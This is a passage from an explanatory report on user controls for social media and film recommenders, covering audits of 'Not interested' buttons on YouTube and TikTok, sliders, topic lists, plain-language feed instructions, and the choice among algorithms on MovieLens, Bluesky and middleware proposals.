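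YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the controls. In Deccan Herald's *YouTube's dislike button rarely shifts recommendations, researchers say*, spokesperson Elena Hernandez says the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. YouTube also said its own surveys found users generally satisfied with their recommendations.

The objection has some force. Somebody who rejects one video about the war in Ukraine may still want news of it, and Mozilla counted every similar video as a failure. Mozilla acknowledged that one click might not justify suppressing a topic for good, and that volunteers might have later watched similar videos. But the objection doesn't explain the results for "Don't recommend channel". After users clicked it, about 0.1% of later recommendations still came from the rejected channel, compared with about 0.4%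 in the group without a working button. Users would expect zero. Some of them may have sought the channel out again, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

### Forty clicks on one topic

Liu, Wu and Resnick reached a nearly opposite conclusion about "Not interested" in August 2022, two months after Mozilla stopped collecting data. They used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one of four topics (the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right). Each account then tried one way of removing the topic from its recommendations 40 times, and the researchers compared its top ten homepage recommendations before and after.

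| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented, Mozilla's volunteers | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage, automated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for new recommendations |

The number of clicks probably explains much of the gap. Mozilla's volunteers each rejected about five videos on any subjects they chose, while an automated account could press "Not interested" up to 40 times on a single topic. The automated accounts also did nothing else between clicks, whereas real people keep watching videos. Each percentage for the automated accounts also comes from a small sample, since five accounts tried each method on each topic and the researchers recorded ten recommendations from each account.

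"Not interested" also removed most videos from channels that the accounts had never rejected. After 40 rounds, alt-right videos had disappeared from the homepages of the five accounts assigned to that topic. This seems to conflict with YouTube's statement that its controls don't filter out whole topics, although the company may mean that no single click does so. When accounts used "Don't recommend channel", almost none of the rejected channels came back, but similar ones took their place.

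None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. Mozilla's volunteers also found the controls slightly less effective there than on the homepage. YouTube seems to choose those recommendations largely to match the current video, so someone who rejects a topic and then watches one video about it will probably see more videos about it.

### TikTok in 2026

A newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested the same kind of button on TikTok's mobile app. It trained automated accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting until the topic made up roughly 40% of the feed. It then copied each account's viewing history into several new accounts, so that accounts with the same history could behave differently from then on.

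In a first test, 30.5% of the next 200 videos were about cooking for accounts that kept watching cooking videos. The share was 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested", about the same as for accounts that had never shown any interest in cooking. The accounts that pressed the button watched each cooking video first, so the click apparently outweighed the viewing. In 15 further runs across the three topics, the button reduced the topic more than skipping did in ten runs and no more in five.

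Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts start watching the topic again. In five of the 15 runs, accounts that had pressed the button soon saw significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept pressing it. Among accounts that had only skipped, the topic came back in 11 of 15 runs. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) reports that unwanted topics could reappear within minutes of a user ceasing to press the button, but leaves out that these accounts had also gone back to watching the videos. The audit did not test whether the effect of a rejection fades when the user doesn't start watching the topic again.

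Whether the topic's return is a fault depends on the user. Somebody who watches cooking videos again may have changed their mind, but somebody trying to give up gambling who watches one betting video in a weak moment would probably want their earlier "Not interested" clicks to count for more. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told the university's news service that a button that does not work as promised is a "dark pattern" (a deceptive design) and violates the European Union's Digital Services Act. TikTok had not responded to the news service when it published the article.

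The broad findings from 2022 still hold. On YouTube then and on TikTok now, rejecting a type of video reduces how often it is recommended, persistent rejection reduces it a lot, and watching such videos later can bring them back. The percentages for YouTube may no longer hold, since they are more than four years old and Google's engineers have since published a better way of learning from dislikes. The paper by Wang, Halpern and colleagues cites Mozilla's report as evidence that users expect a quick response.

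Audits go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits three years later and found that the situation had changed significantly. Data obtained from TikTok under European privacy law also suggested that the recommender may ignore deliberate actions by automated accounts in some audits. The clicks clearly registered in the cooking test by Kaplan and colleagues, but it is harder to rule out that the recommender ignored clicks in runs where the button did no better than skipping.

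### Starting again with a reset

A reset clears what the recommender has learned about a user, so it suits people who dislike most of their feed. TikTok lets users refresh the For You page, and Instagram announced its own reset in November 2024. Kaplan and colleagues did not test TikTok's refresh function, and independent tests of Instagram's reset are hard to find.

The closest evidence comes from the YouTube accounts that deleted videos from their watch history. Each had watched 40 videos on its topic and then made 40 deletions, nearly clearing its history. Videos from the political left fell from 30% of the homepage to none, and videos from the political right from 24% to 4%. Antitheist videos fell only from 32% to 24%, a change that could be due to chance. Clearing the history thus worked well for most topics but left antitheist videos largely in place, perhaps because YouTube also uses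 signals outside the watch history.

A reset also removes too much. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a friend's suspected illness. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed keeps recommending material about the disease. A reset would remove that material along with the herons, the local news and everything else the recommender had got right. It would also leave open what Trattner regards as the pressing question, whether a user's instruction or their later behaviour should prevail when the two conflict.

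### When people notice that a button has failed

For *‘Nothing changed’*, Mozilla surveyed 2,757 users of its extension about their past attempts to control YouTube's recommendations. Of those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% saw no change, 27.6% saw a change and 23.0% had mixed results. Nearly a quarter of the mixed group said that unwanted videos had disappeared and later returned, and one wrote that "the algorithm seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long."

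Many participants had developed workarounds. Some avoided videos they wanted to see because they feared what YouTube would recommend next, and one person logged out to watch Super Bowl commercials. Others opened separate accounts or used private browsing. Five said they had stopped using YouTube. Mozilla argues that needing such workarounds erodes people's confidence that they can make meaningful choices on the platform.

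Ineffective buttons could plausibly reduce trust in YouTube, but Mozilla's survey doesn't show that they do. People who install an extension called RegretsReporter are likely to distrust YouTube already, and Mozilla did not measure their trust before and after they used a button that didn't work. Its experiment could have tested this, because one group spent up to seven months with a button that did nothing. Mozilla could have asked whether this group trusted YouTube less than volunteers whose button worked, but it invited people to take the survey when they downloaded the extension, before they could have used the button. The result is hard to predict, since people sometimes like controls that do nothing.

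Users without ties to Mozilla were less pessimistic. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, people who had used "Not interested" to remove unwanted videos rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5 on average. They gave "Don't recommend channel" 4.10 and "Dislike" 2.52. In the tests with automated accounts, "Not interested" was much more effective than "Don't recommend channel", so users' ratings did not match the measured effects. Users may trust "Don't recommend channel" more because they can easily see that a channel has gone, while hardly anyone counts how many videos about a topic they saw last week.

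## Sliders, topic lists and written instructions

A "Not interested" button helps only after the recommender has shown someone something they dislike. Other controls let people state their preferences in advance, by moving a slider, editing a list of topics or writing an instruction in ordinary language. Without them, someone who wants more photographs of herons has to steer the feed by liking every bird photo and scrolling quickly past everything else. People who try this still feel they have little influence, according to *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (2025).

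### The popularity slider

A slider gives the user control of one number in the ranking formula. A film site with a popularity slider might score each film like this:

score = (1 − a) × predicted rating + a × popularity

The predicted rating is the software's estimate of how many stars this user would give the film. Popularity measures how many other people have watched it, on the same scale as the rating. The user sets the weight *a* by moving the slider between 0, where only the predicted rating counts, and 1, where everyone gets the same list of the most popular films.

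Suppose a little-known documentary has a predicted rating of 4.6 and a popularity of 1.0, while a hit film has a predicted rating of 4.1 and a popularity of 4.5.

| Slider setting (a) | Documentary | Heist film |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | 4.10 |
| 0.1 | 4.24 | 4.14 |
| 0.2 | 3.88 | 4.18 |

The heist film ranks above the documentary whenever a is greater than 0.125. Someone who moved the slider from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore see no change in the order of these two films, and might decide that the slider does nothing.

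F. Maxwell Harper and colleagues gave users popularity controls on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the GroupLens research group. They hypothesized that any recommender fits some users' expectations better than others' (RecSys, *Session 1a*, 2015). GroupLens' *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* reports that users found the lists they had adjusted more helpful for choosing something to watch than the original lists, better suited to their preferences, and more suitable in popularity.

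Most users wanted more popular films, apparently because MovieLens had been recommending films that were too obscure. GroupLens could have pleased many of them by changing the default, without adding a slider. But some users wanted to keep the list they had, and a minority wanted more obscure films, so any single setting would have suited some people badly. The formula above helps that minority only if a can be negative. When a is −0.1, the documentary scores 4.96 and the heist film 4.06, which widens the gap between them. People may also judge a list more favorably when they have just adjusted it themselves.

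### More controls and more effort

Each extra control gives users more say over their recommendations but also something else to understand. *How Do Different Levels of User Control Affect Cognitive Load and Acceptance* (Jin, Cardoso and Verbert, 2017) examined this trade-off with a music recommender that used Spotify data. Ninety Spotify users tried it at three levels of control, in mixed order. At the lowest level they could only sort and rate the recommended songs. At the middle level they could also choose which artists, songs and genres the recommender started from, and at the highest they could also set how much each of these counted.

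After each round, participants rated 20 recommended songs and filled in a standard questionnaire on how demanding the task had been. Three groups of 30 used different recommendation algorithms. The table shows results averaged across the groups.

| Level of control | Effort (0–100) | Rating of the songs (1–5) | Share of clicks when every control was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort and rate songs | 32 | 2.4 | 55.6% |
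| Also choose the starting artists, songs and genres | 44 | 3.0 | 27.7% |
| Also set the weights | 53 | 3.4 | 16.7% |

People liked the songs more and worked harder as they gained control. The differences between the lowest and highest levels of control were statistically significant on both measures for all three algorithms. Choosing the starting points raised ratings more than setting the weights did, and with one algorithm, setting the weights added almost nothing (3.27 against 3.21).

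Jin and colleagues suspect that the lowest level did badly partly because participants could not change the starting points the system had picked. The click figures may also understate interest in the sliders, because participants had to rate every song at the end and rating counted as a low-level control. Jin and colleagues conclude that mainly people with a lot of experience of recommenders want the sliders, since 91% of those who wanted them had such experience. This is weak support, because 87% of all participants said they were familiar with recommenders.

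In a follow-up study, *Effects of Personal Characteristics on Music Recommender Systems* (2018), Jin, Tintarev and Verbert varied three controls independently instead of adding one on top of another: removing and reordering songs, choosing the starting points, and setting the weights. They assigned 240 people to eight versions of the recommender, 30 to each, which covered every combination of the controls. Participants spent at least ten minutes making a playlist for an occasion such as a rock night or a dance party.

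People with no controls reported the least effort. Choosing starting points or setting weights raised it, but having both took less effort than adding the two increases would suggest. People with all three controls accepted the most songs, without a significant rise in effort. One plausible reason is that the controls are more useful together, since there is little point in deciding how much an artist counts if you can't change the artist.

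The two studies differ on whether more control requires more effort. In 2017 each person tried all three levels and could compare them, whereas in 2018 each person saw one version, and groups of 30 are too small to reveal modest differences. The 2018 results for single controls are also hard to interpret. In the statistical model, letting people only choose starting points or only set weights reduced the number of songs they accepted, yet Jin and colleagues conclude that acceptance was lowest with no controls. Every participant also saw the whole interface, with unavailable controls greyed out, which could have annoyed people who had only one that worked.

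Listeners who knew more about music had a higher opinion of the recommendations, which led them to accept more, but they also found it harder to choose, which lowered acceptance. Both studies recruited paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and ordinary listeners might spend less time adjusting sliders than these participants did.

### Editable topic lists

Many people would find a list of topics easier to understand than a weight. Instagram's Your Algorithm shows users the topics it has inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove some. The company began testing it for Reels in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Users can also share their list publicly (Leech, *How to train your algorithm*). TikTok's Manage Topics page works more like a set of sliders,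 one for each of several broad subjects such as sport or travel.

A topic list requires the service to label posts by subject. It can then raise or lower the scores of posts with a given label, or gather more of them as candidates for ranking. In the earlier example, the joke about a rival football club scored 0.40 and the neighbour's heron 0.21. If the user adds "birds" to their list, a bonus of 0.20 for matching posts raises the heron to 0.41 and first place, while a bonus of 0.10 raises it to 0.31 and leaves it second.

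Platforms decide how much weight to give a user's stated preferences relative to predicted engagement, just as they decide how much weight to give hiding a post or replying to one. A user who asks for more posts about herons and sees no change cannot tell whether the platform gave the request too little weight or had no more heron posts to show.

As with a broad "Not interested" filter, a fan who removed "football" to avoid the mockery would lose the match reports too.

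### Instructions in ordinary language

A written instruction can make that distinction, for instance by asking for football without the jokes about rival clubs. In December 2025, Meta began testing written instructions on Threads, its text-based social network, after users had started posting joke requests to the algorithm. A user who posts "Dear Algo" followed by a request to see more or less of something has their feed adjusted to match. According to Leech, the change is temporary, and other people can see and repost the request if the profile is public.

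A temporary change suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television finale, but it is a nuisance for someone with a permanent dislike. If each request lasted three days, a person who never wanted to see gambling would have to post about 120 times a year. They might also prefer not to tell their followers why they want to avoid it, and Leech expects marketers to exploit the public requests.

YouTube has tested a chatbot that lets viewers privately choose from preset options or describe the videos they want in their own words. In September 2025, Elon Musk promised that X users would soon be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, X's chatbot. On October 13, 2026, Facebook began letting users type what they like into a chatbot prompt, for both the main feed and Reels, as well as add and remove topics (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). When someone clicks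 "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it.

Meta and YouTube have published little about these tools beyond descriptions of what they do. Facebook promises that recommendations will update in real time, but a feed can change at once without changing in the way the user meant. Figures on how many people have edited their topics, and whether they liked their feeds more afterward, would be more useful. The best hint about use comes from Instagram's Adam Mosseri, who said in June 2026 that the company was looking for ways to make more people aware of Your Algorithm, such as letting them open it by dragging down the home screen, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*. This suggests that most users had not yet found it.

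### Testing the idea with films and discomfort

Researchers have published more about their own prototypes, but they have tested them on very few people. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for logging and reviewing films, spent eight minutes looking for their ideal recommendations with each of two systems. One was an ordinary recommender based on their ratings, and the other also took requests in plain language. On seven-point scales, participants rated the ease of expressing their preferences at 6.2 with written requests and 3.2 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9.

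The researchers set the weight that balances stated preferences against predicted engagement at 0.995. If this weight works like *a* in the slider formula, the recommendations depended almost entirely on what users asked for. A company that earns money from engagement might set it much lower, giving its users a weaker version of what the 19 participants liked.

*Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes another prototype, which works without the platform's cooperation. The researchers interviewed 15 people about recommendations that made them uncomfortable. One participant had searched for adult products out of curiosity and then kept seeing them. Another was happy to watch horror during the day but hated getting it at night.

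The interviewees complained about "Not interested" buttons. Thirteen found the options too vague to convey their reasons, 12 were unsure whether the platform was acting on their clicks, and 11 worried that something they wanted to hide for a while might disappear for good.

The team's tool, DiscomfortFilter, keeps a list of rules in ordinary language, each with its own on/off switch. A language model checks each recommendation from the platform against the active rules and hides those that match. Someone who hates horror at night can turn on a rule against it in the evening and turn it off in the morning. The tool also logs what it hides and why, so that users can correct it.

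Ten of the 15 interviewees said they would struggle to describe their filtering needs unprompted, so DiscomfortFilter also builds a profile to start the conversation. Each time the user clicks on an item, the software picks another that was on screen at the time and that the user ignored. The language model suggests why the user preferred one to the other and turns the reasons into features, such as "practical advice" or "celebrity gossip". The software links each less preferred feature to the one preferred over it, and after many clicks it ranks them all with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links between them. A chatbot then shows the user the profile and asks what is wrong with it.

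Twenty-four people used the filter for a week on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and Liu and colleagues report that it helped them express their needs and removed recommendations they disliked. On a related test, a small open model with 3.8 billion parameters did about as well as leading commercial models when given the profile. A model that small can run on a personal device, which matters to people who dislike being watched. But the filter can only remove recommendations, so it can't show users a topic the platform never sends them.

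### Building a feed from a description

Bluesky is a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds for its users. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) built a tool for Bluesky that turns a description into a complete feed. A language model converts the description into a list of sources (accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds) and a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit both lists. The software then collects recent posts from the listed sources.

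Next, the model gives every post a score from 0 to 10. Posts that the user strongly prefers get 8 to 10, posts on subjects the user hasn't mentioned get 3 or 4, and posts the user never wants to see get 0 and are removed. Finally, the software ranks the rest by relevance, recency and popularity. The user chooses the weights from four presets, which work like the popularity slider but with two more factors.

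Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. In 15 of these feeds, they asked it to filter something out. One participant successfully used it to see researchers' posts about their research without their posts about politics. Seven people then judged samples of posts from 14 of the feeds against the users' instructions. They rated 70% as relevant, 16% as irrelevant and 7% as posts that Bonsai should have excluded. At that rate, someone who reads 50 posts will see three or four that they had asked not to see, which is a lot if the subject is distressing.

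Some participants were relieved that their clicks no longer shaped the feed. "I don't have to be selective about my behavior", said one, who could now like or reply to a post without worrying about the consequences. Others no longer felt they had to follow colleagues out of politeness, even if it made their feed worse. These comments are relevant to hostility because the TikTok users whom Smith and colleagues described complained, among other things, of the fear that one careless click would ruin the feed.

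Some participants found it hard to write down what they wanted. One wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this when other people had to live through it. Another said it felt bad to write explicit rules for an echo chamber, although they knew their ordinary feed was one too. A service can also do harm by following instructions faithfully. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) ask what a platform should do if it can infer that somebody who wants dieting videos has an eating disorder, and whether it may or even must go against their request.

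### Settings that people don't find

Platforms argue that users can keep the default settings they like and change the rest, according to Charnsethikul, Zunquti and colleagues (2025). The main objection is that most people never change the defaults. Stray and colleagues list "recommender controls that people use" among the field's open problems. Karrie Karahalios, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in the university's *Uncovering online algorithms* (2015), "While the levers exist, people don't use them because they're hidden".

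Surveys are consistent with this. Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works* found that notable shares of adult American users had never tried to influence their feed and felt that ordinary users had little control over it. Karahalios later worked with Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues to test her explanation in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online* (2020). They asked 75 people whether each of 35 Facebook settings existed, 11 of which were made up. The average participant got 23 right, one fewer than they would have by saying that all 35 existed. Half the participants did no better than chance. People who spent more time on Facebook were more confident but no more accurate.

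In the second part of the study, 36 people logged in to their own accounts and tried to find six settings. Every participant whose results the researchers could analyse made at least one mistake. Ten people asked to permanently delete an account chose a setting that only suspended it. Two refused to attempt a task because they were sure Facebook would never allow it. One of them, asked to turn off a kind of targeted advertising, said that "the Zuck wants money and ads are how he does it". Distrust of a platform can therefore keep people from looking for controls meant to reduce that distrust.

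After the researchers showed participants each setting, 33 of 35 (94%) changed at least one. This suggests that people lack awareness of the settings more than interest in them, although participants with a researcher present may feel that they ought to change something. The result also doesn't show that the changes did what people wanted. Eight participants wrongly thought that their changes to the advertising settings would mean fewer advertisements.

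Where a control sits seems to make a large difference to whether people use it. Before the tour, 86% had unfollowed someone, which they could do from the feed, while only about 35% had changed a setting found only on the advertising preferences page. But moving a control closer doesn't guarantee that it will improve the feed. *The Illusion of Control* (2018) found that using social media services' existing controls made little difference to people's satisfaction, and that users often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly.

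Supporters of written instructions reply that people no longer need to find the right setting or know what it is called. The Bonsai study supports this for the initial setup of a feed. A participant who had used Bluesky's older feed builders, in which users write logical rules, said that a feed like the one Bonsai made in five minutes would previously have taken hours.

Four of the 15 participants put a lot of further work into keeping their Bonsai feed good and thought it worthwhile, while five made a few changes and stopped. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either gave up on it or built another. One had asked for people nearby, which Bonsai had no data to find, but it suggested accounts anyway without explaining the problem. Another went back to the chronological feed, saying that a custom feed could save them time but would also take time. The participants were interested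 enough in feeds to volunteer for a study, so the share of ordinary users who would persist is probably smaller than four in 15.

Facebook's follow-up questions may be a better answer to this objection than its chatbot prompt, because they reach people when something has just annoyed them and ask for a few words about one post. Hsu and colleagues recommended putting settings on the thing they control, and most of the people Liu, Li and colleagues interviewed wanted to give their reasons. Answering is still work, and some dislikes are hard to describe. A Bonsai participant who struggled to say what a good feed would be like mentioned the American judge who could not define pornography but knew it when he saw it. Several participants wanted to show the software examples of posts instead, which is close to what the "Not interested" button already does.

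## Choosing among several algorithms

Sliders, topic lists and written instructions adjust a service's own recommender. Some services let users replace it. In the earlier example, the joke about a rival football club outscored the neighbour's heron by 0.40 to 0.21 because a reply had a weight of 10. An algorithm that ignored replies would give the joke 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 and the heron 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16, so the heron would rank first. Someone who can switch between the two algorithms can choose the feed they prefer without learning what a weight is.

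A platform may offer only algorithms it runs itself. X does this with its two timelines, and Threads has tested letting people choose which feed the app opens on, as Gamble reports in *Threads Will Allow Users to Set Their Default Feed*. Bluesky goes further by letting outsiders supply the ranking.

### Switching algorithms on MovieLens

The best experiment on this kind of choice comes from MovieLens, the film site that also tested the popularity slider. For *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (2015), Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues randomly assigned 3,005 existing users to start with one of three algorithms when a new version of the site launched in November 2014. The site notified users that they could switch. The algorithms had names from role-playing games, chosen to be memorable without revealing exactly what the algorithms did.

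| Name | How it predicts a user's rating of a film | Description on the site |
|---|---|---|
| Peasant | The film's average rating, adjusted for how generously the user rates | Non-personalized |
| Warrior | The user's ratings of films with similar rating patterns | Based on ratings |
| Wizard | How well 50 numbers learned for the user match 50 learned for the film (matrix factorisation) | Based on ratings |
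| Bard | The groups of films the user says they like | Based on movie group point allocation |

Nobody started on the Bard, but anyone could switch to it. Over the next five months, 748 people (24.9%) changed algorithm at least once, and 539 (18% of all users) settled on a different algorithm from their first. Among those who switched, the Wizard was the most common final choice, closely followed by the Warrior, with the other two well behind. Because the site labelled the Peasant "non-personalized", some people may have avoided it for its description rather than its recommendations.

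Half of the people who switched algorithms made their first change within ten minutes, and 63% made all their changes in a single visit. (One user switched 7,296 times, nearly two-thirds of all the changes in the data.) Picking an algorithm therefore took less upkeep than maintaining the custom feeds in the Bonsai study, where some participants kept revising their instructions.

People who switched algorithms were also more likely to sign in again at least a week later (83.4%, against 54.5% of those who didn't switch). This doesn't show that choice keeps people on a site, because Ekstrand and colleagues randomised the starting algorithm but gave everyone the menu. Keen users are probably more likely both to explore a menu and to come back, and anyone who first switched on a later visit had already come back. MovieLens could have tested the effect by hiding the menu from a random half of its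 users.

Among people who never switched, the starting algorithm made no difference to whether they returned. This comparison is also limited, because the people who most disliked their algorithm had probably switched and so were excluded.

Ekstrand and colleagues could not predict who would switch algorithms, or which one they would choose, from the age of a user's account, the number of films they had rated or the variety of those films. This is a good argument for offering a choice, because the site could not have used those facts to assign each person the right algorithm. However, people may not choose well at first glance. An earlier paper, *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues, 2014), found that users comparing short lists were less satisfied with the more unfamiliar ones. On the live site, users tended to settle on the Wizard, which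 recommended less popular films. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar films put people off mainly at the start, though they had no direct evidence that this explained the preference for the Wizard.

### How an outside feed works on Bluesky

Bluesky introduced custom feeds in 2023. Its developers argued that the trouble with mainstream feeds was not algorithms as such but central control, secrecy and the pursuit of engagement, and that users should have an "open and diverse marketplace of algorithms" (Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues, *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*, 2024). The technical guide to the network, AT Protocol's *Write a Custom Feed*, sets out what happens when someone opens one of these feeds:

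1. Bluesky looks up which server hosts the feed.
2. It asks that server for posts.
3. The server returns a list of post addresses.
4. Bluesky adds the text, pictures, authors' names and like counts, and displays the posts.

The request also identifies the user, so a server can return a different list for each person. Bluesky places no constraints on the list. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a personalized feed that shows researchers posts about new papers from the accounts they follow.

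Most feeds use simple rules, such as matching keywords. A feed about herons could collect every new public post that contains the word "heron". It would include a photograph of a heron only if the caption named the bird, and it would also include a football joke that mentioned one. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports interviews with 24 people who run feeds and two developers of feed-building tools. Nearly all the feeds relied on keywords, and 21 of the 24 creators used an outside tool. Some creators admitted that they didn't fully understand their own filters and avoided changing them.

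The server sends only addresses, so whoever runs it can choose and order posts but cannot edit them. They can also change the feed without telling anyone. One creator demonstrated this by turning a joke feed into one about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned to their home screens. Another pointed out that someone could buy a popular feed and use it to promote an agenda. Most feeds do not publish their rules, and publishing them would show spammers which words to use.

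### How many people use custom feeds

The number of feeds has grown quickly. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) counted 40,398 in April 2024, and Zhou and colleagues analysed 88,302 in January 2026. Most have almost no audience. Only 49,069 of these had any likes, the median among those was three, and 121 had more than 1,000.

There is no public figure for how many people leave Bluesky's default feed, because the network does not reveal which feeds people pin or read. Likes are the closest available measure. The feeds had about 1.32 million likes in total, and Zhou and colleagues found 33.2 million accounts, so at most 4% of accounts had liked a feed. The true share must be lower, because some people like many feeds. Quelle and Bovet (2024) found that people who liked any feeds liked more than 14 on average. If that is still true, the likes came from about 94,000 people, or 0.3%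 of accounts.

But many people use a feed without liking it. AT Protocol's *MySky* reports more than 60,000 daily users for MySky, a feed whose ranking users can adjust. The most-liked feed on the whole network had collected only 53,800 likes in its lifetime, according to bskycheck's *Top Bluesky Custom Feeds This Week*. Many of the 33.2 million accounts are also dormant. For both reasons, the share of active people who use custom feeds could be well above 4%. Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds*, an advertisement for a feed-building tool, claims 12 million users without explaining whom it counts.

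Bluesky's default has also changed. In 2024 it was a chronological feed of followed accounts. By August 2026, Suder's *A complete guide to Bluesky* explained how people who preferred that feed could make it their main one and remove Discover, the company's own ranked feed. Someone who has read the chronological feed throughout would have counted as staying with the default in 2024 but might count as leaving it now. The most reliable figures on leaving a default come from other services: 18% on MovieLens, and 24% in the X experiment, the share of participants who were using the chronological timeline when it began.

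Bluesky offers tens of thousands of algorithms to choose from, but its mobile app went from about 22.1 million monthly users at the end of 2024 to 10.7 million in the spring of 2026. These figures are Similarweb estimates quoted in *Bluesky lost half its active users* (Lagidze, 2026). The decline is weak evidence against custom feeds, because the earlier figure followed a surge of new users around the US election, and people leave a social network for many reasons.

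The most-liked custom feed on Bluesky, For You, is a personalised algorithm. It finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked recently. One person built it and runs it from a gaming PC, according to the feed's own site, *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*. An admirer quoted there calls it "basically the discover but way way better and actually fun". Its popularity suggests that many people who look for an alternative don't object to personalisation itself. They may object to a company's version of it, or just want better recommendations.

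Feed creators told Zhou and colleagues that newcomers often didn't know custom feeds existed, and one complained that Bluesky's directory still showed the top feeds from two years earlier. The company's latest response is Attie, an app that builds a feed from a description in ordinary language. Jay Graber, who stepped back from running Bluesky to work on it, unveiled it in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky's new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). It uses Anthropic's Claude and launched by invitation only. Six months later it was still in testing and separate from the main app, and public usage figures are hard to find. The headline of MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* described Bluesky's users as "not keen". Attie removes the work of writing filters, but people still have to know they can replace their feed.

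### The middleware proposal

Long before Attie, a Stanford working group that included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed something similar for the largest platforms. Facebook, Twitter and Google would hand the moderation of political content to competing companies, which the group called middleware because their software would sit between the platform and the user. The platforms would still store posts and accounts, but each user would pick a company to filter and rank what they saw. Civil rights organisations and trusted news outlets, for example, might offer their own versions.

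The group wanted to reduce platforms' power over political speech rather than make users happier. In *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021), Fukuyama argued that the main alternatives (breaking up the companies, regulating content, letting people move their data elsewhere, and privacy law) were all inadequate. But the proposal also addresses a complaint of the #RIPInstagram protesters, who objected to being ruled by a commercial algorithm. Fukuyama's early example was NewsGuard, a browser plugin that rates the credibility of more than 6,000 news sources, according to Stanford's *Radical Proposal*.

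### Who pays and who sees the data

Bluesky's experience suggests that middleware is hard to fund. The creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed were unpaid hobbyists. The developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds had about 150 sponsors and a single $1,000 grant from Bluesky, but donations no longer covered his server costs. The operator of one of the largest news feeds earned an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 in a year from ads, which make up about 2% of the feed's posts, and gave away about half the money.

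Supporters can reply that the cost per person is small. Running all of MySky's software costs thousands of dollars a month, and a monthly bill of $5,000 would come to $1 a year for each of its 60,000 daily users. Collecting that dollar is difficult, however, and the news feed's yearly income would cover only about two weeks of such a bill. MySky is trying to address this by letting other developers use its system, so that each doesn't have to process every post on the network. Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, who introduced MySky to the public, wrote a 2024 paper on middleware with Fukuyama and others, so MySky is partly an attempt to make the proposal work. But a larger platform would have far more posts to process, and a provider that relied on advertising would have the same reason as Facebook to keep people scrolling.

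Middleware also raises a privacy problem that one user's consent cannot solve. To rank posts that friends share only with each other, an outside company has to read them, and the friends never agreed to that. Suppose everyone has 190 friends and a random 1% of users sign up with outside companies. The chance that none of a person's friends has signed up is 0.99 to the power of 190, or about 15%, so about 85% of people would have at least one friend whose company could read their posts.

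Privacy is less of a problem on Bluesky because posts are public. A service like NewsGuard also avoids the problem, since it rates publishers and needs no data about anyone's friends. Zhou and colleagues suggest that platforms could share anonymised totals, such as how often people clicked on a post or scrolled past it. But a feed with less data about its users will usually predict their tastes less well, so people who left other platforms to avoid tracking may find that the best alternative feeds depend on it too. Bluesky has begun giving feed developers more detailed records of what people do in their feeds. One creator welcomed this because it made "real recommendation work" possible, while a tool developer wished that nobody collected the data at all.

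### Why a platform would agree

Platforms sell advertising in the feed, so they have little reason to let competitors take it over. Smith and colleagues doubted that platforms would do so without regulation. Bluesky set out to give others control of the feed, but it still had better data for its own Discover feed than outsiders had for theirs, and it did little to promote their feeds.

In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), Fukuyama replies that middleware is the most politically realistic of the alternatives, though he acknowledges technological, business and governmental obstacles to it. Competition may help a little. Gamble attributes Threads' test of letting users choose their default feed to pressure from Bluesky, which then had 20 million users, but Threads kept control of its main algorithm. Legal pressure seems to do more. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*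 (2026), by DiResta and Kramer, Josh Kramer notes that before its agreement with the attorneys general, Meta had maintained for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them.

### Feeds that confirm people's views

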